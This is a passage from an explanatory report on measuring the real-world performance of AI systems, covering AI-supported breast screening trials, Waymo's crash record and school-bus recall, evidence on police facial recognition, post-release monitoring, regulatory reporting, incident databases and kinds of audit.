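AI support also reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%. A hospital may want it for that reason even if it finds no more cancers, provided that it isn't noticeably worse. MASAI was therefore a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a set margin. The researchers set the margin at 20%, which would allow about one extra interval cancer for every 2,800 women.

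The rate in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is just below the limit of 1.20, so AI-supported reading passed. The result doesn't show that it was better, because the interval includes 1.

Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers". That is the best single estimate, but the trial didn't establish it. There were 82 interval cancers in the group screened with AI support and 93 in the other group, a difference of 11. If the two screening methods were equally good, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about √(82 + 93), or 13. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. A trial would need more than a million women to have an 80% chance of confirming a true reduction of 12%.

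The AI group also had fewer invasive interval cancers (75 against 89) and fewer of the more aggressive subtypes (43 against 59). These differences are encouraging, but they too are small enough to be due to chance.

The evidence for higher sensitivity is stronger (*p* = 0.031), but most of the increase came from finding more cancers at screening rather than from having fewer interval cancers afterwards. Sensitivity here is the share of all cancers, including interval cancers, that screening found. The published percentages imply that screening found about 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other. If the AI group had had 93 interval cancers, as the other group did, its sensitivity would still have been 338 / (338 + 93), or 78.4%.

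Screening with AI found about 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the next two years. Some of the others may be cancers the next screening would have caught, and some may be overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have caused symptoms. A European expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, thinks a real benefit is more likely because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Later screening rounds would provide better evidence, because if AI found these cancers early, the women in the AI group should have fewer at their next screening.

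The trial did not include data on race or ethnicity, so it can't show whether AI support works equally well across racial and ethnic groups. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, who heads a breast imaging unit in Barcelona, points this out in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) and adds that the researchers tested one AI system on one type of mammography machine in one country, with moderately to highly experienced radiologists. They also didn't assess cost-effectiveness or long-term outcomes, including deaths from breast cancer.

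### What PRAIM adds

The German PRAIM study was more than four times as large as MASAI, but its radiologists decided for themselves when to use AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 461,818 women at 12 screening sites. They counted an examination in the AI group if at least one of its two radiologists used the AI software to report on it.

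Letting radiologists choose which program to use biased the comparison. The software labelled some examinations "normal", and radiologists could see that label before choosing a program. Some radiologists read the "normal" examinations in the AI program and then switched to their old program for the rest. The AI group therefore received more of the examinations unlikely to show cancer.

The researchers had not expected this and had to change their analysis. For each examination, they estimated how likely its radiologists were to use the AI program, given the software's label. They then gave the most weight to examinations whose radiologists were about as likely to use the program as not.

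| Per 1,000 women | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, before adjustment | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, after adjustment | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, before adjustment | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, after adjustment | 37.4 | 38.3 |

After adjustment, radiologists found 17.6% more cancers with AI (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). The recall rate with AI was 16% higher before adjustment but slightly lower after it, so the conclusion about recalls depends on whether the adjustment was right. The researchers checked the adjustment by analysing a sham intervention, which should have had no effect. The estimated effect was 0.8%, with a confidence interval of −9.9% to 11.6%, so some bias could remain.

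The number of cancers found after software alerts doesn't depend on the adjustment. The software displayed an alert when a radiologist judged an examination clear but the software had classified it as highly suspicious. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 of these alerts, and 204 of those women had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues argue that screening would have missed these cancers without the alerts, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them.

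More than half of the extra cancers in the adjusted figures were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that may never spread. Its detection rate rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000. The rate for invasive cancer rose from 4.8 to 5.2, an increase that could be due to chance. Data on interval cancers take two to three years to collect, and the paper has none, so it can't show how many of the extra diagnoses helped the women.

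MASAI is better evidence that AI support caused the difference between the groups, because radiologists couldn't choose which women were in each group. PRAIM is better evidence of how such software performs in varied conditions, because it covered 119 radiologists, mammography machines from five makers and several software updates. It also revealed an unexpected habit. Its authors include employees of Vara, which makes the software.

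### How many miles it takes to measure a death rate

Researchers can't easily assign journeys at random to driverless cars and human drivers, so they compare crashes per mile. Comparing death rates this way takes a very large number of miles, which Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated in 2016.

Suppose a car causes *r* deaths per mile. If deaths occur independently, the probability of driving *n* miles without one is

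(1 − *r*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*rn*)

The human rate that Kalra and Paddock used was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a driverless car does better, the car must go so far without a death that a car with the human rate would manage it only 5% of the time. Setting e^(−*rn*) to 0.05 gives *rn* ≈ 3, so

*n* ≈ 3 / *r* = 3 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

The same rule of three gives an upper limit on a face recognition system's error rate after a test with no errors. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) concludes that measuring safety accurately could be impossible until a great many autonomous vehicles are on the road. Paddock said in a RAND statement quoted by Fortune (2016) that no developer had at that time logged more than about 1.3 million autonomous miles.

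The 275 million figure assumes that nobody dies. A single death raises it to about 435 million. If the car's true death rate is 20% below the human rate, it takes about 5 billion miles to show that it is lower, because over shorter distances the difference amounts to only a few deaths.

The website Driverless Future argues that the calculation should count fatal crashes rather than deaths, since one crash can kill several people. By its count, 35,091 people died in 32,166 crashes, so this change would raise the required distance from 275 million to about 300 million miles. Testing injury rates takes far less driving because injuries are more common. At RAND's figure of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles for human drivers, about 4 million miles without an injury would be enough.

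### Waymo's crash record

Waymo runs driverless taxis in several American cities. Its *Safety Impact* covers 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver up to June 2026. It compares the number of crashes Waymo had with the number average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas.

| Worst outcome of the crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Reduction | Approximate 95% confidence interval |
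|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| An airbag opened in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo shows its confidence intervals as bars on a chart. The intervals in the table come from a standard calculation using the published rates and crash counts. They cover only chance variation in Waymo's crashes, not errors in the figures for human drivers.

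Waymo has driven enough miles to settle the comparison with human drivers for crashes causing any injury and for airbag crashes. It has probably driven enough to settle it for serious-injury crashes too, with about three instead of an expected 58. The human rate would have to be wrong by a factor of more than six to erase that difference. Waymo had seven crashes that injured pedestrians, 93% fewer than the roughly 93 expected.

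These results don't show whether Waymo's fleet causes fewer deaths than human drivers. At the national rate, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would still have a 5% chance of causing none and a 21% chance of causing at most one. Waymo reports that it has driven too few miles to test fatal crashes separately.

Results for single cities can also be weak evidence. Waymo reports 100% fewer serious-injury crashes in the Atlanta area, but it had driven only 8.6 million miles there. Human drivers would have had about two such crashes over that distance, and a system no safer than them would have none about 15% of the time by chance.

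### Objections to the comparison

The first source of doubt is the human benchmark, which comes from police records that omit many minor crashes. For injury crashes, Waymo corrects for this by assuming that 32% go unreported. Without the correction, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for serious injuries or airbag deployments, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

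Average human driving also includes drunk or distracted drivers and old cars, so a careful driver in a new car is a higher standard. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, the insurer Swiss Re and Waymo compared Waymo's driverless taxis with recent models driven by people. Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than the newer cars and 92% fewer than all cars, so the age of other people's cars explains very little of the gap. No comparable figures exist for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

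The mix of roads mainly limits how widely the results apply. Waymo adjusts the human rate to match the parts of each city where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day. The comparison leaves out freeways, and none of the cities has much snow. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) note that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. So the results don't show how the cars would do on a rural road in winter.

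Another concern is that Waymo has an interest in the result and also supplies the mileage, wrote the main studies and made many of the choices behind the result. But the methods have passed peer review, the crashes come from federally required reports, and Waymo publishes the data so others can repeat the calculation.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) offers a partial check that doesn't need mileage figures. It compares the mix of crash types for driverless cars from all reporting companies with the mix for human drivers. If one type of crash falls by a larger percentage than crashes overall, its share of the total shrinks. In Waymo's figures, collisions between vehicles at intersections make up about 39% of the injury crashes expected of human drivers but only 8% of Waymo's own. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* reports differences in the same direction as Waymo's studies. This supports the pattern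 but can't confirm the 82% reduction, because shares don't measure how often crashes happen.

None of these figures isolates the effect of computer vision. Waymo's cars also use other sensors, and staff can advise them remotely in unusual situations. The totals combine years of different software versions, so they don't show whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before it.

### Why arrests don't measure benefit

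Police forces usually present arrests as the benefit of live facial recognition. The Home Office credits cameras in London with more than 1,300 arrests between January 2024 and September 2025, according to Liberty Investigates' *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias*. This figure shows that officers acted on alerts, but not how many arrests the cameras added. Officers might have found some of the same people at home the following week, or made other arrests if they hadn't been standing beside a camera van.

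In 22 deployments, Essex Police's live facial recognition system scanned more than 353,000 faces and produced 173 correct alerts, which led to 143 interventions and 57 arrests, according to ID Tech Wire's *Essex Police reports 57 arrests after live facial recognition evaluation* (2026). To measure a benefit, an evaluator would also have to find out how many arrests led to a charge or conviction, and whether fewer people became victims of crime. The 86 interventions without an arrest matter too, because some may have protected the public, for example by revealing that an offender had broken a court order, while others may only have delayed someone.

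The Metropolitan Police reports that during its six-month live facial recognition pilot in Croydon, crime in the area fell by 10.5% compared with the same period a year earlier, and violence against women and girls fell by 21%. Police Professional's *MPS claims crime fall during Croydon LFR pilot* (2026) is more cautious, saying that the pilot "coincided with" the fall.

That wording is right, because a comparison with the previous year can't separate the cameras' effect from that of everything else that changed. Crime may have been falling across London, or the extra officers may have deterred offenders. Police also tend to send new technology to places where crime has recently been high, and an unusually bad year is often followed by a better one. The force ran 24 operations in six months, about one a week, so the cameras would have needed a lasting effect to reduce crime on the other days.

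### What a controlled deployment would compare

A better study would start with pairs of similar town centres and toss a coin to decide which of each pair gets the cameras. Both would get the same number of extra officers, since otherwise the study would measure the effect of officers and cameras together. The evaluator would then compare the changes:

effect = (change in crime with cameras) − (change in crime without cameras)

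If crime fell by 10% in the centres with cameras and by 8% in the others, the estimated effect would be a fall of two percentage points. The evaluator should also count crime in neighbouring streets, because offenders may move there. Before the study begins, the police should publish what they will measure and how large an effect would justify the cost and the intrusion.

Crime figures vary so much that a study might need dozens of town centres to detect a modest effect. Another design directly tests whether cameras catch people who would otherwise stay free. If the police have more wanted people than they can put on a watchlist, they can choose at random which lower-priority names to add, then compare how quickly they arrest the people they added and those they left off. The police would still list everyone suspected of serious violence, so the result wouldn't apply to those suspects.

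Either study should record harm as carefully as benefit, including stops of innocent people and any sign that people have begun to avoid the area.

### Police trials in Britain, Germany and France

Past police trials of facial recognition did very little to measure its effects on the public. *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (2025), a study by Yeung and Li led from the University of Birmingham, examined trials in London, South Wales, Berlin and Nice between 2016 and 2020. It distinguishes functional performance (how well the software matches faces) from operational effectiveness (whether using it achieves something worthwhile).

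The Berlin and Nice trials used volunteers and mainly tested functional performance. The 312 participants in the first phase of the Berlin trial carried transmitters that recorded when they passed a camera, so the researchers could count misses as well as false alarms. But the German interior ministry hadn't defined success in advance. It later announced an accuracy of 80%, whereas Yeung and Li cite success rates between 12% and 65.8%. The city of Nice declared its three-day trial a success, although one part had only eight volunteers.

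London and South Wales searched for people the police really wanted, so their trials could have measured operational effectiveness. Yeung and Li identify several reasons why they didn't:

- The police set no threshold for success beforehand.
- They changed the conditions from one trial to the next. London's watchlists ranged from 42 to 2,401 people, which made the results hard to compare.
- They stationed many officers near the cameras to respond to alerts. Ordinary patrols rarely have so many officers in one place, so the results may not carry over to everyday policing.
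- They couldn't count the wanted people whom the cameras missed.
- At one London site, the cameras were in a shopping centre, some distance from where local crime was concentrated.

Cardiff University researchers who evaluated the South Wales trials of live facial recognition could not quantify any effect on crime prevention. The National Physical Laboratory's 2020 report on the London trials nevertheless concluded that the technology would help to "make London safer". Yeung and Li call that conclusion methodologically indefensible. The report compared the trials favourably with conventional manhunts, but it did not calculate the cost of the equipment, and a manhunt is usually for one dangerous person rather than a list of unrelated suspects.

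None of the four trials was designed to measure harm either, although observers in London saw some. Five plain-clothes officers stopped a 14-year-old Black boy in school uniform, led him into a side street by the wrists and then found that the alert was wrong. In another case, police fined a man for disorderly behaviour after he covered his face to avoid the cameras.

These trials are old, and the software has improved greatly since. Better matching would reduce wrong alerts, but it wouldn't supply the missing comparison. The Croydon pilot, which began more than five years after the last of these trials, still measured crime against the previous year.

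### The case for learning through deployment

Supporters of police use of live facial recognition argue that forces can gather evidence about it only by using it. Asress Gikay, a law lecturer at Brunel University, argues in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework* (2026) that bans and moratoria prevent researchers from collecting the data needed to design good safeguards. If Britain had banned the technology, he writes, the police would not have arrested more than 900 wanted people in a single year or commissioned two independent studies of bias.

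He is right that laboratory tests can't show the effect on crime, and a controlled trial is itself a deployment. But the 900 arrests have the same weakness as other arrest totals, and years of use without a comparison group have left the effect on crime unclear. Yeung and Li also want field trials, but only after a legal assessment and with safeguards for the people whose faces the police scan. The practical disagreement is therefore largely about whether the police should have to show a benefit before they adopt the technology permanently. The Metropolitan Police adopted it permanently in January 2020 without referring to the findings of its own trials.

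Some people within policing also want better evidence. The Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI* calls for common reporting standards and a register of AI tools, so that forces can learn whether the tools work technically and whether they "help in practice".

The expansion of live facial recognition in England and Wales offers a chance to measure its effects on the public. In January 2026, the Home Office announced funding for 40 more camera vans, which would bring the total to 50, but Statewatch reports that the department had not announced which forces would receive them or when. If the Home Office drew lots for the order of delivery, the forces still waiting would serve as a comparison group. This would disrupt the rollout little, since the forces can't all receive their vans at once, and no force would have to give up the technology permanently.

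## Monitoring performance after release

Even a well-run trial measures a system only as it was during the trial. MASAI, the Swedish breast screening trial, reported its main result at least three years after enrolling its last participants, and a hospital that buys the software now may get a later version. The hospital's patients, scanners and staff will also change, so it has to keep checking performance for as long as it uses the system.

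Performance can change even if nobody touches the software. Engineers call a gradual change of this kind "drift".

| What changes | Example | Where the change may show first |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A clinic starts inviting younger women | Patients' ages, share of examinations flagged |
| Cameras | A hospital replaces a scanner | Image brightness, share of unreadable images |
| Software | An update alters the scores | Distribution of scores on the day of the update |
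| Users | Radiologists stop searching areas the system left unmarked | Reading time, share of outputs overridden |

### What to record and watch

For each case, the system should log the time, site, camera, image quality, score, threshold and software version, along with what the user did next. Without the version and threshold, nobody can tell whether alerts rose because the patients changed or because the system was updated. A police force that deletes the faces of people who don't match a watchlist can still keep daily counts and the distribution of scores.

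Statistics on inputs and outputs give the quickest warning. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a month and the system usually flags 100 of them. If only chance were at work, the number would stay between about 70 and 130 in nearly every month, so 150 flags would be a clear sign that something had changed, but would not show whether the system had become worse.

A serious decline can also leave these statistics almost unchanged. Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 women a month, 6 of whom have cancer. If the system's sensitivity falls from 90% to 80%, it flags an average of 0.6 fewer cancers a month. The expected number of flags falls from 100 to 99.4, which no one would notice. To detect the decline, the clinic has to find out which women had cancer, including those the system did not flag.

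Re-reading a random sample of unflagged examinations is an inefficient way to find missed cancers. At 90% sensitivity, the 900 unflagged examinations each month contain 0.6 cancers on average, so a radiologist who re-read 100 of them a month would find a missed cancer about once every 15 months. A better sample includes more of the examinations that scored just below the threshold. The clinic might take the 50 highest-scoring unflagged examinations and a random 50 of the other 850. Each cancer found in the random group then counts as 17, because that group is a 1-in-17 sample. Re-reading can't find tumours that aren't visible on the images, so the clinic also needs to match its records against a cancer registry.

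The clinic should decide in advance which results will trigger a review and which will make staff stop using the system. A doubling of unreadable images might call for a review within a week, while a system that gives every scan the same score should go offline at once. Before introducing a tool, hospitals should settle who has the authority to act, says Marcus Schabacker, head of ECRI, a nonprofit that works on the safety of medical technology (Health Data Management, *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI*, 2026). The article distinguishes between overriding one output, suspending the system across a unit, and bringing it back into use.

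Updates are easier to check than gradual drift if the hospital has kept its private test set from before the purchase. It can run each new version on, say, 200 scans with confirmed cancer before staff use it. If the update has reduced sensitivity from 90% to 80%, misses will rise from about 20 to about 40, and the hospital will know the same day. It should also run the new version on healthy scans to check for extra false alarms. This test can't detect a change in patients or scanners, because the scans stay the same.

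### How long a clinic would wait

A control chart plots a count over time and raises an alarm when the count reaches a set limit. For the clinic with 1,000 screenings a month, the expected number of missed cancers is 0.6 a month at 90% sensitivity and 1.2 at 80%. If misses occur independently and average *μ* a month, the probability of at least four in one month is

1 − e^(−*μ*)(1 + *μ* + *μ*²/2 + *μ*³/6)

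This is 0.34% when *μ* is 0.6 and 3.4% when *μ* is 1.2. With a limit of four, the clinic would have a false alarm about once in 25 years, but after a real fall in sensitivity it would wait 30 months on average for an alarm. In that time, it would miss about 36 cancers instead of 18. One clinic in ten would still have had no alarm after five and a half years.

| Chart | Limit | Average time between false alarms | Average wait after sensitivity falls to 80% |
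|---|---|---|---|
| One clinic, monthly count | 3 misses | 3.6 years | 8 months |
| One clinic, monthly count | 4 misses | 25 years | 30 months |
| One clinic, yearly count | 13 misses | 31 years | 18 months |
| Ten clinics together, monthly count | 14 misses | 23 years | 3 months |

Lowering the limit to three would be sensible if a review takes little effort, since noticing the fall almost two years sooner is worth one unnecessary review every few years. A yearly count also helps, because it combines months that each look unremarkable. The 18-month figure is for a fall that comes at the start of a counting year. A cumulative chart carries a running total from month to month, so reviewers don't have to wait for the year to end.

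Pooling helps most if all ten clinics have the same problem, as they might after a software update. But if sensitivity falls at only one of them, the expected total rises from 6 to 6.6 misses a month, and the pooled chart would take about ten years to raise an alarm. The clinics therefore need separate charts as well as a shared one.

These waits are also calculated as if the clinic learned of each missed cancer in the month it happened. Many are found only as interval cancers or at the next screening, perhaps two years later. Each one belongs on the chart under the month of the original mammogram, so the most recent months look better than they were.

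### What the US regulator has asked

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States, asked for advice on this problem in September 2025. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that many AI devices have been tested mainly on past data or static benchmarks, which are "not designed to predict behavior in dynamic, real-world environments". It asks about six subjects:

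- which measures of safety and performance people use, and over what period
- what tools they use, and how they divide the work between experts and automatic monitoring
- where the data come from, and how to deal with gaps in them
- what triggers a closer evaluation, and how to respond when performance declines
- how users' behaviour affects performance over time
- what obstacles and incentives exist, and how to protect patients' privacy

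The FDA said it was not proposing any change in policy, but Jennifer Newberger, a lawyer who writes about the agency, saw reason for manufacturers to be wary. In *Request for Comments* (2025), she asks what legal authority the FDA would have to require monitoring for devices it had already authorised without that requirement. She argues that special duties for AI devices would need a change in the law.

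In August 2026, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which included monitoring after release as a topic. The paper drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. In November, Schabacker announced that ECRI had an FDA contract to help develop a way of evaluating AI devices in real use. Yesil's *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027 and analyse 12 months of data for public dashboards. If the 12 months begin after recruitment ends, full results can't appear before spring 2028. None of these steps in itself requires manufacturers to measure how their devices perform in hospitals.

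### Early recalls

Recalls offer some evidence of what goes wrong after release. Recalling a medical device can mean correcting it, for example with a software fix, or removing it from use. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, matched 950 AI devices cleared by the FDA with recall records from November 2024. They found 182 recalls involving 60 of the devices (6.3%). Diagnostic or measurement errors accounted for 109 of the recalls.

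Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43.4%) came within a year of clearance, about twice the rate earlier research had found for all devices cleared by the same route. Many AI devices are new, so they have had little time for late recalls. To allow for this, the study also estimated the share of devices still free of recalls over time. That share was 96.6% after one year, 93.5% after three and 91.8% after five, so the risk of a first recall was about 3.4% in the first year, 1.6% a year in the next two and 0.9% a year in the two after that.

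Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and period of clearance. Most of these devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, which does not require manufacturers to test them prospectively on people. Lee and colleagues suggest requiring such tests, or granting clearances that lapse unless the manufacturer supplies confirming data.

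The study can't show that missing validation caused the recalls. It relied on public summaries, which may leave out tests that a company carried out. Publicly traded companies made 53.2% of the devices but had 91.8% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too quickly, but the companies' products may also have more users to notice faults. The study also left out software updates that companies did not label as recalls. A spokesperson for the US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that the department was "not able to confirm" the numbers.

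Few AI medical devices have been tested on patient outcomes. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, could link only 34 of the devices cleared by December 2025 to a registered prospective trial. Three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Some of the others will have been tested on stored images, so these figures don't show what share had no validation at all.

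### Why reports undercount diagnostic errors

In the United States, manufacturers and hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries that a medical device may have caused or contributed to, and manufacturers must also report certain malfunctions. This works best for visible failures, such as a pump that stops. Software that misses a cancer shows no sign of malfunction. The doctor who signed the report may blame herself, and if the patient returns a year later with a tumour, the new doctor may not know that software read the first scan.

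A miss appears in the records only if someone discovers it, connects it with the software and files a report. If people discovered half of 100 missed cancers, connected a fifth of those with the software, and reported half of the ones they connected, the regulator would receive five reports. False alarms are even less likely to appear, because an unnecessary biopsy with a healthy result can look like ordinary caution.

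Reports also omit the number of scans the software processed, so five reports could come from 1,000 scans or from a million. Schabacker said ECRI had extended its own device-problem reporting network to cover AI and had begun receiving reports. Such reports can reveal a new kind of failure, but a hospital still needs the labelled sample to estimate sensitivity.

### What the US crash order covers

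Since 2021, American companies have had to report many crashes involving automated driving under a standing order from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator. The *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect in June 2025, covers crashes involving self-driving systems or partly automated ones that a driver supervises, if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before the crash.

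| Crash | Self-driving system | System with a supervising driver |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag opens, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Report within five days | Report within five days |
| A vehicle needs towing, with none of the above | Report within five days | No report |
| Other property damage above $1,000, or lesser damage if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Report by the 15th of the next month | No report |

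In May 2026, NHTSA said it would keep the order in this form. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early warning of defects and says it is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons between systems. Companies do not have to report near misses or mileage under the order, and without mileage its data can't yield crash rates like those Waymo publishes. NHTSA expects about 9,100 crash reports a year. The order runs for three years, and NHTSA plans to turn it into a permanent regulation.

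Even the number of reports needs careful interpretation. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will hear about more crashes than one that relies on customers' complaints. NHTSA also warns on its data page that companies misclassified some past crashes, confusing self-driving systems with those that a driver supervises.

Reporting under the order was quick after a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. Waymo told the regulator the same day and filed the required report five days later, according to NHTSA (2026). The company said the child had minor injuries. But the order would not have required a report if the car had narrowly missed the child.

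### The robotaxis that passed school buses

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly stopped or slowed for such buses and then drove on. Waymo gives its account of the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking priority vehicles, such as buses. This caused no known problem with stopped school buses until a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes determined that the car was in the bus's way and moved it to clear the path. As in the Tempe crash, a test of detection alone would have missed the fault. Replaying recordings of stopped school buses through the new release could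 have revealed it, if the test checked whether the car stayed still until the signals ended.

Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September and dates the first known case to 22 September. Its engineers noticed that cases were becoming more frequent and found the cause in October. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions. Waymo detected its problem far faster than the clinic's control chart did, partly because a car driving past a stop arm is visible at once.

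The crash order did not require Waymo to report these cases because its cars had not hit anything. NHTSA opened its investigation on 17 October because of a media report about a car in Atlanta. In *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), NHTSA judged other cases likely because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. The school district in Austin, Texas, then documented 19 violations by Waymo cars. In a 24 November email published as *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (Topka, 2025), NHTSA official Tanya Topka asked Waymo whether it had a fix and would file a recall. Waymo filed the recall on 10 December, after every car had received the update.

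Waymo said it believed the November update had made its cars better than human drivers at handling school buses, and it refused to suspend service near schools, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The violations continued. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports preliminary findings on an incident in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The update had changed how the software behaved around buses, but this error came from the remote worker. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, so human drivers made the same mistake.

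In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that the inquiry is not a finding against the company, and that Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

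The incidents show that the fix did not end the problem, but they don't rule out an improvement, because the period after the update was much longer than the period before. Suppose there were 10 incidents a month for two months before the fix and 4 a month for nine school months afterwards. Then 36 of the 56 incidents, or 64%, would come after the fix, although the monthly rate had fallen by 60%. The fleet's size and mileage may also have changed. A better measure would be the number of illegal passes per 1,000 encounters with a stopped school bus, before and after the update. Waymo could calculate this from its logs and check it against footage from the buses' cameras.

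### The wrong version of the right product

A vendor may improve its software for years while a customer goes on using an old version. When the National Physical Laboratory tested the face search software in the UK's Police National Database, the version in use dated from 2020. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* shows that three versions mattered:

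| Version | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| FaceVACS-DBScan 5.5, with the B12 algorithm | The police database |
| cognitec_007 | Cognitec's latest entry in the US government's face recognition tests, submitted in 2024 |
| FaceVACS-DBScan 5.9, with the B16 algorithm | Cognitec's current product in 2025 |

In the US tests, the false match rate for the group with the most errors, West African women aged 65 and over, fell from 1.9% for a 2018 entry to 0.5% for cognitec_007. However, the police were not running cognitec_007. Cognitec says the accuracy and bias of cognitec_007 lie between those of B12 and B16. If so, the 0.5% would understate the false match rate of the police system and overstate that of the newest product. Cognitec had also completely replaced its face detector after B12, so the two products could differ in which faces they find as well as in how well they match them.

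The laboratory avoided this problem by testing the police version, and found large differences between ethnic groups. A police force that relies on a published benchmark should first check that the product, version and algorithm match its own. An upgrade also needs testing, because a new algorithm may score the same pair of faces differently, so a threshold chosen for the old one could produce many more false matches or misses.

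Old versions can stay in use for more than a decade. In 2025, police in New South Wales, Australia, stopped using a Cognitec algorithm they had licensed in 2011 and never updated. They gave no official reason. Biometric Update suggests that contracts could limit how long a customer may use a version. A contract could also require the vendor to announce every change, so that the customer knows when to retest.

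### What incident databases can count

Incident databases collect cases in which AI systems caused harm or nearly did. The AI Incident Database, for example, stores news reports and groups them by event. One well-documented case can show that a failure is possible, so evaluators can use the database to find failure modes that developers didn't anticipate and write tests for them.

The number of entries is a poor measure of how often failures happen. The laboratory's findings on the UK police database appear as a single incident, although they concern software that police use for hundreds of thousands of searches a year. One of the stored reports, The Telegraph's *Facial recognition cameras ‘more likely to wrongly flag black and Asian people’* (2025), also mentions ten false alerts from the Metropolitan Police's live cameras, four of which officers dismissed without approaching anyone. An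 editor could reasonably count those alerts as one incident, as ten, or as six if the dismissed alerts are excluded.

Entries also depend on what journalists notice. A wrongful arrest with a named victim is more likely to make the news than a missed tumour, and a famous company attracts more coverage than an obscure one. If the number of entries doubles in a year, the systems may have become worse, more people may be using them, or reporters may be paying more attention. To tell these apart, an evaluator needs to know how many times people used each system and how thoroughly anyone looked for errors.

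## Auditing the system and acting on the findings

An audit is a documented check of a system and its use against stated requirements, which may come from a law, a technical standard or an organisation's own promises. Unlike an entry in an incident database, an audit should oblige someone to fix problems, because someone has to answer its findings. Some auditors measure error rates and others only read policies and interview staff, so a buyer who hears that a system has passed an audit still needs to ask who did it and what they examined.

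### Four kinds of audit

| Kind | Who chooses the questions | What the auditor can see | Who has to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | The organisation's own audit team | Code, training data, records and staff | The organisation's managers |
| Commissioned | The customer, in a contract with the auditor | Whatever the contract allows | The customer, if it chooses to |
| Regulatory | A public body, within its legal remit | Policies, records and staff, and sometimes the software | The organisation under audit, which may face legal action |
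| Adversarial | Outside researchers, journalists or campaigners | The public product, or documents they manage to obtain | Nobody, unless publicity or a court forces a reply |

Auditors with the most access to a system are usually the least independent. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart and colleagues, 2020) explains that outsiders can often only give a product inputs and look at its outputs, because companies protect their training data as trade secrets. Outsiders also tend to arrive after release, when the system may already have harmed people. A company's own auditors can look inside a product before anyone uses it, but they work for the company they are judging.

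Outsiders can audit some systems without access to the software. The campaign group Big Brother Watch used freedom of information law to get South Wales Police's figures on the face scans that officers make by phone. Bot Mutiny's *South Wales Police Face Scans Selected Ethnic Minority People at 24%* (2026) reports that officers scanned 257 adults and 14 children in 2025, two of them under ten. The force said the ethnic mix of those scanned raised "concerns about disproportionality" and that it was reviewing its approach.

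### An internal audit before release

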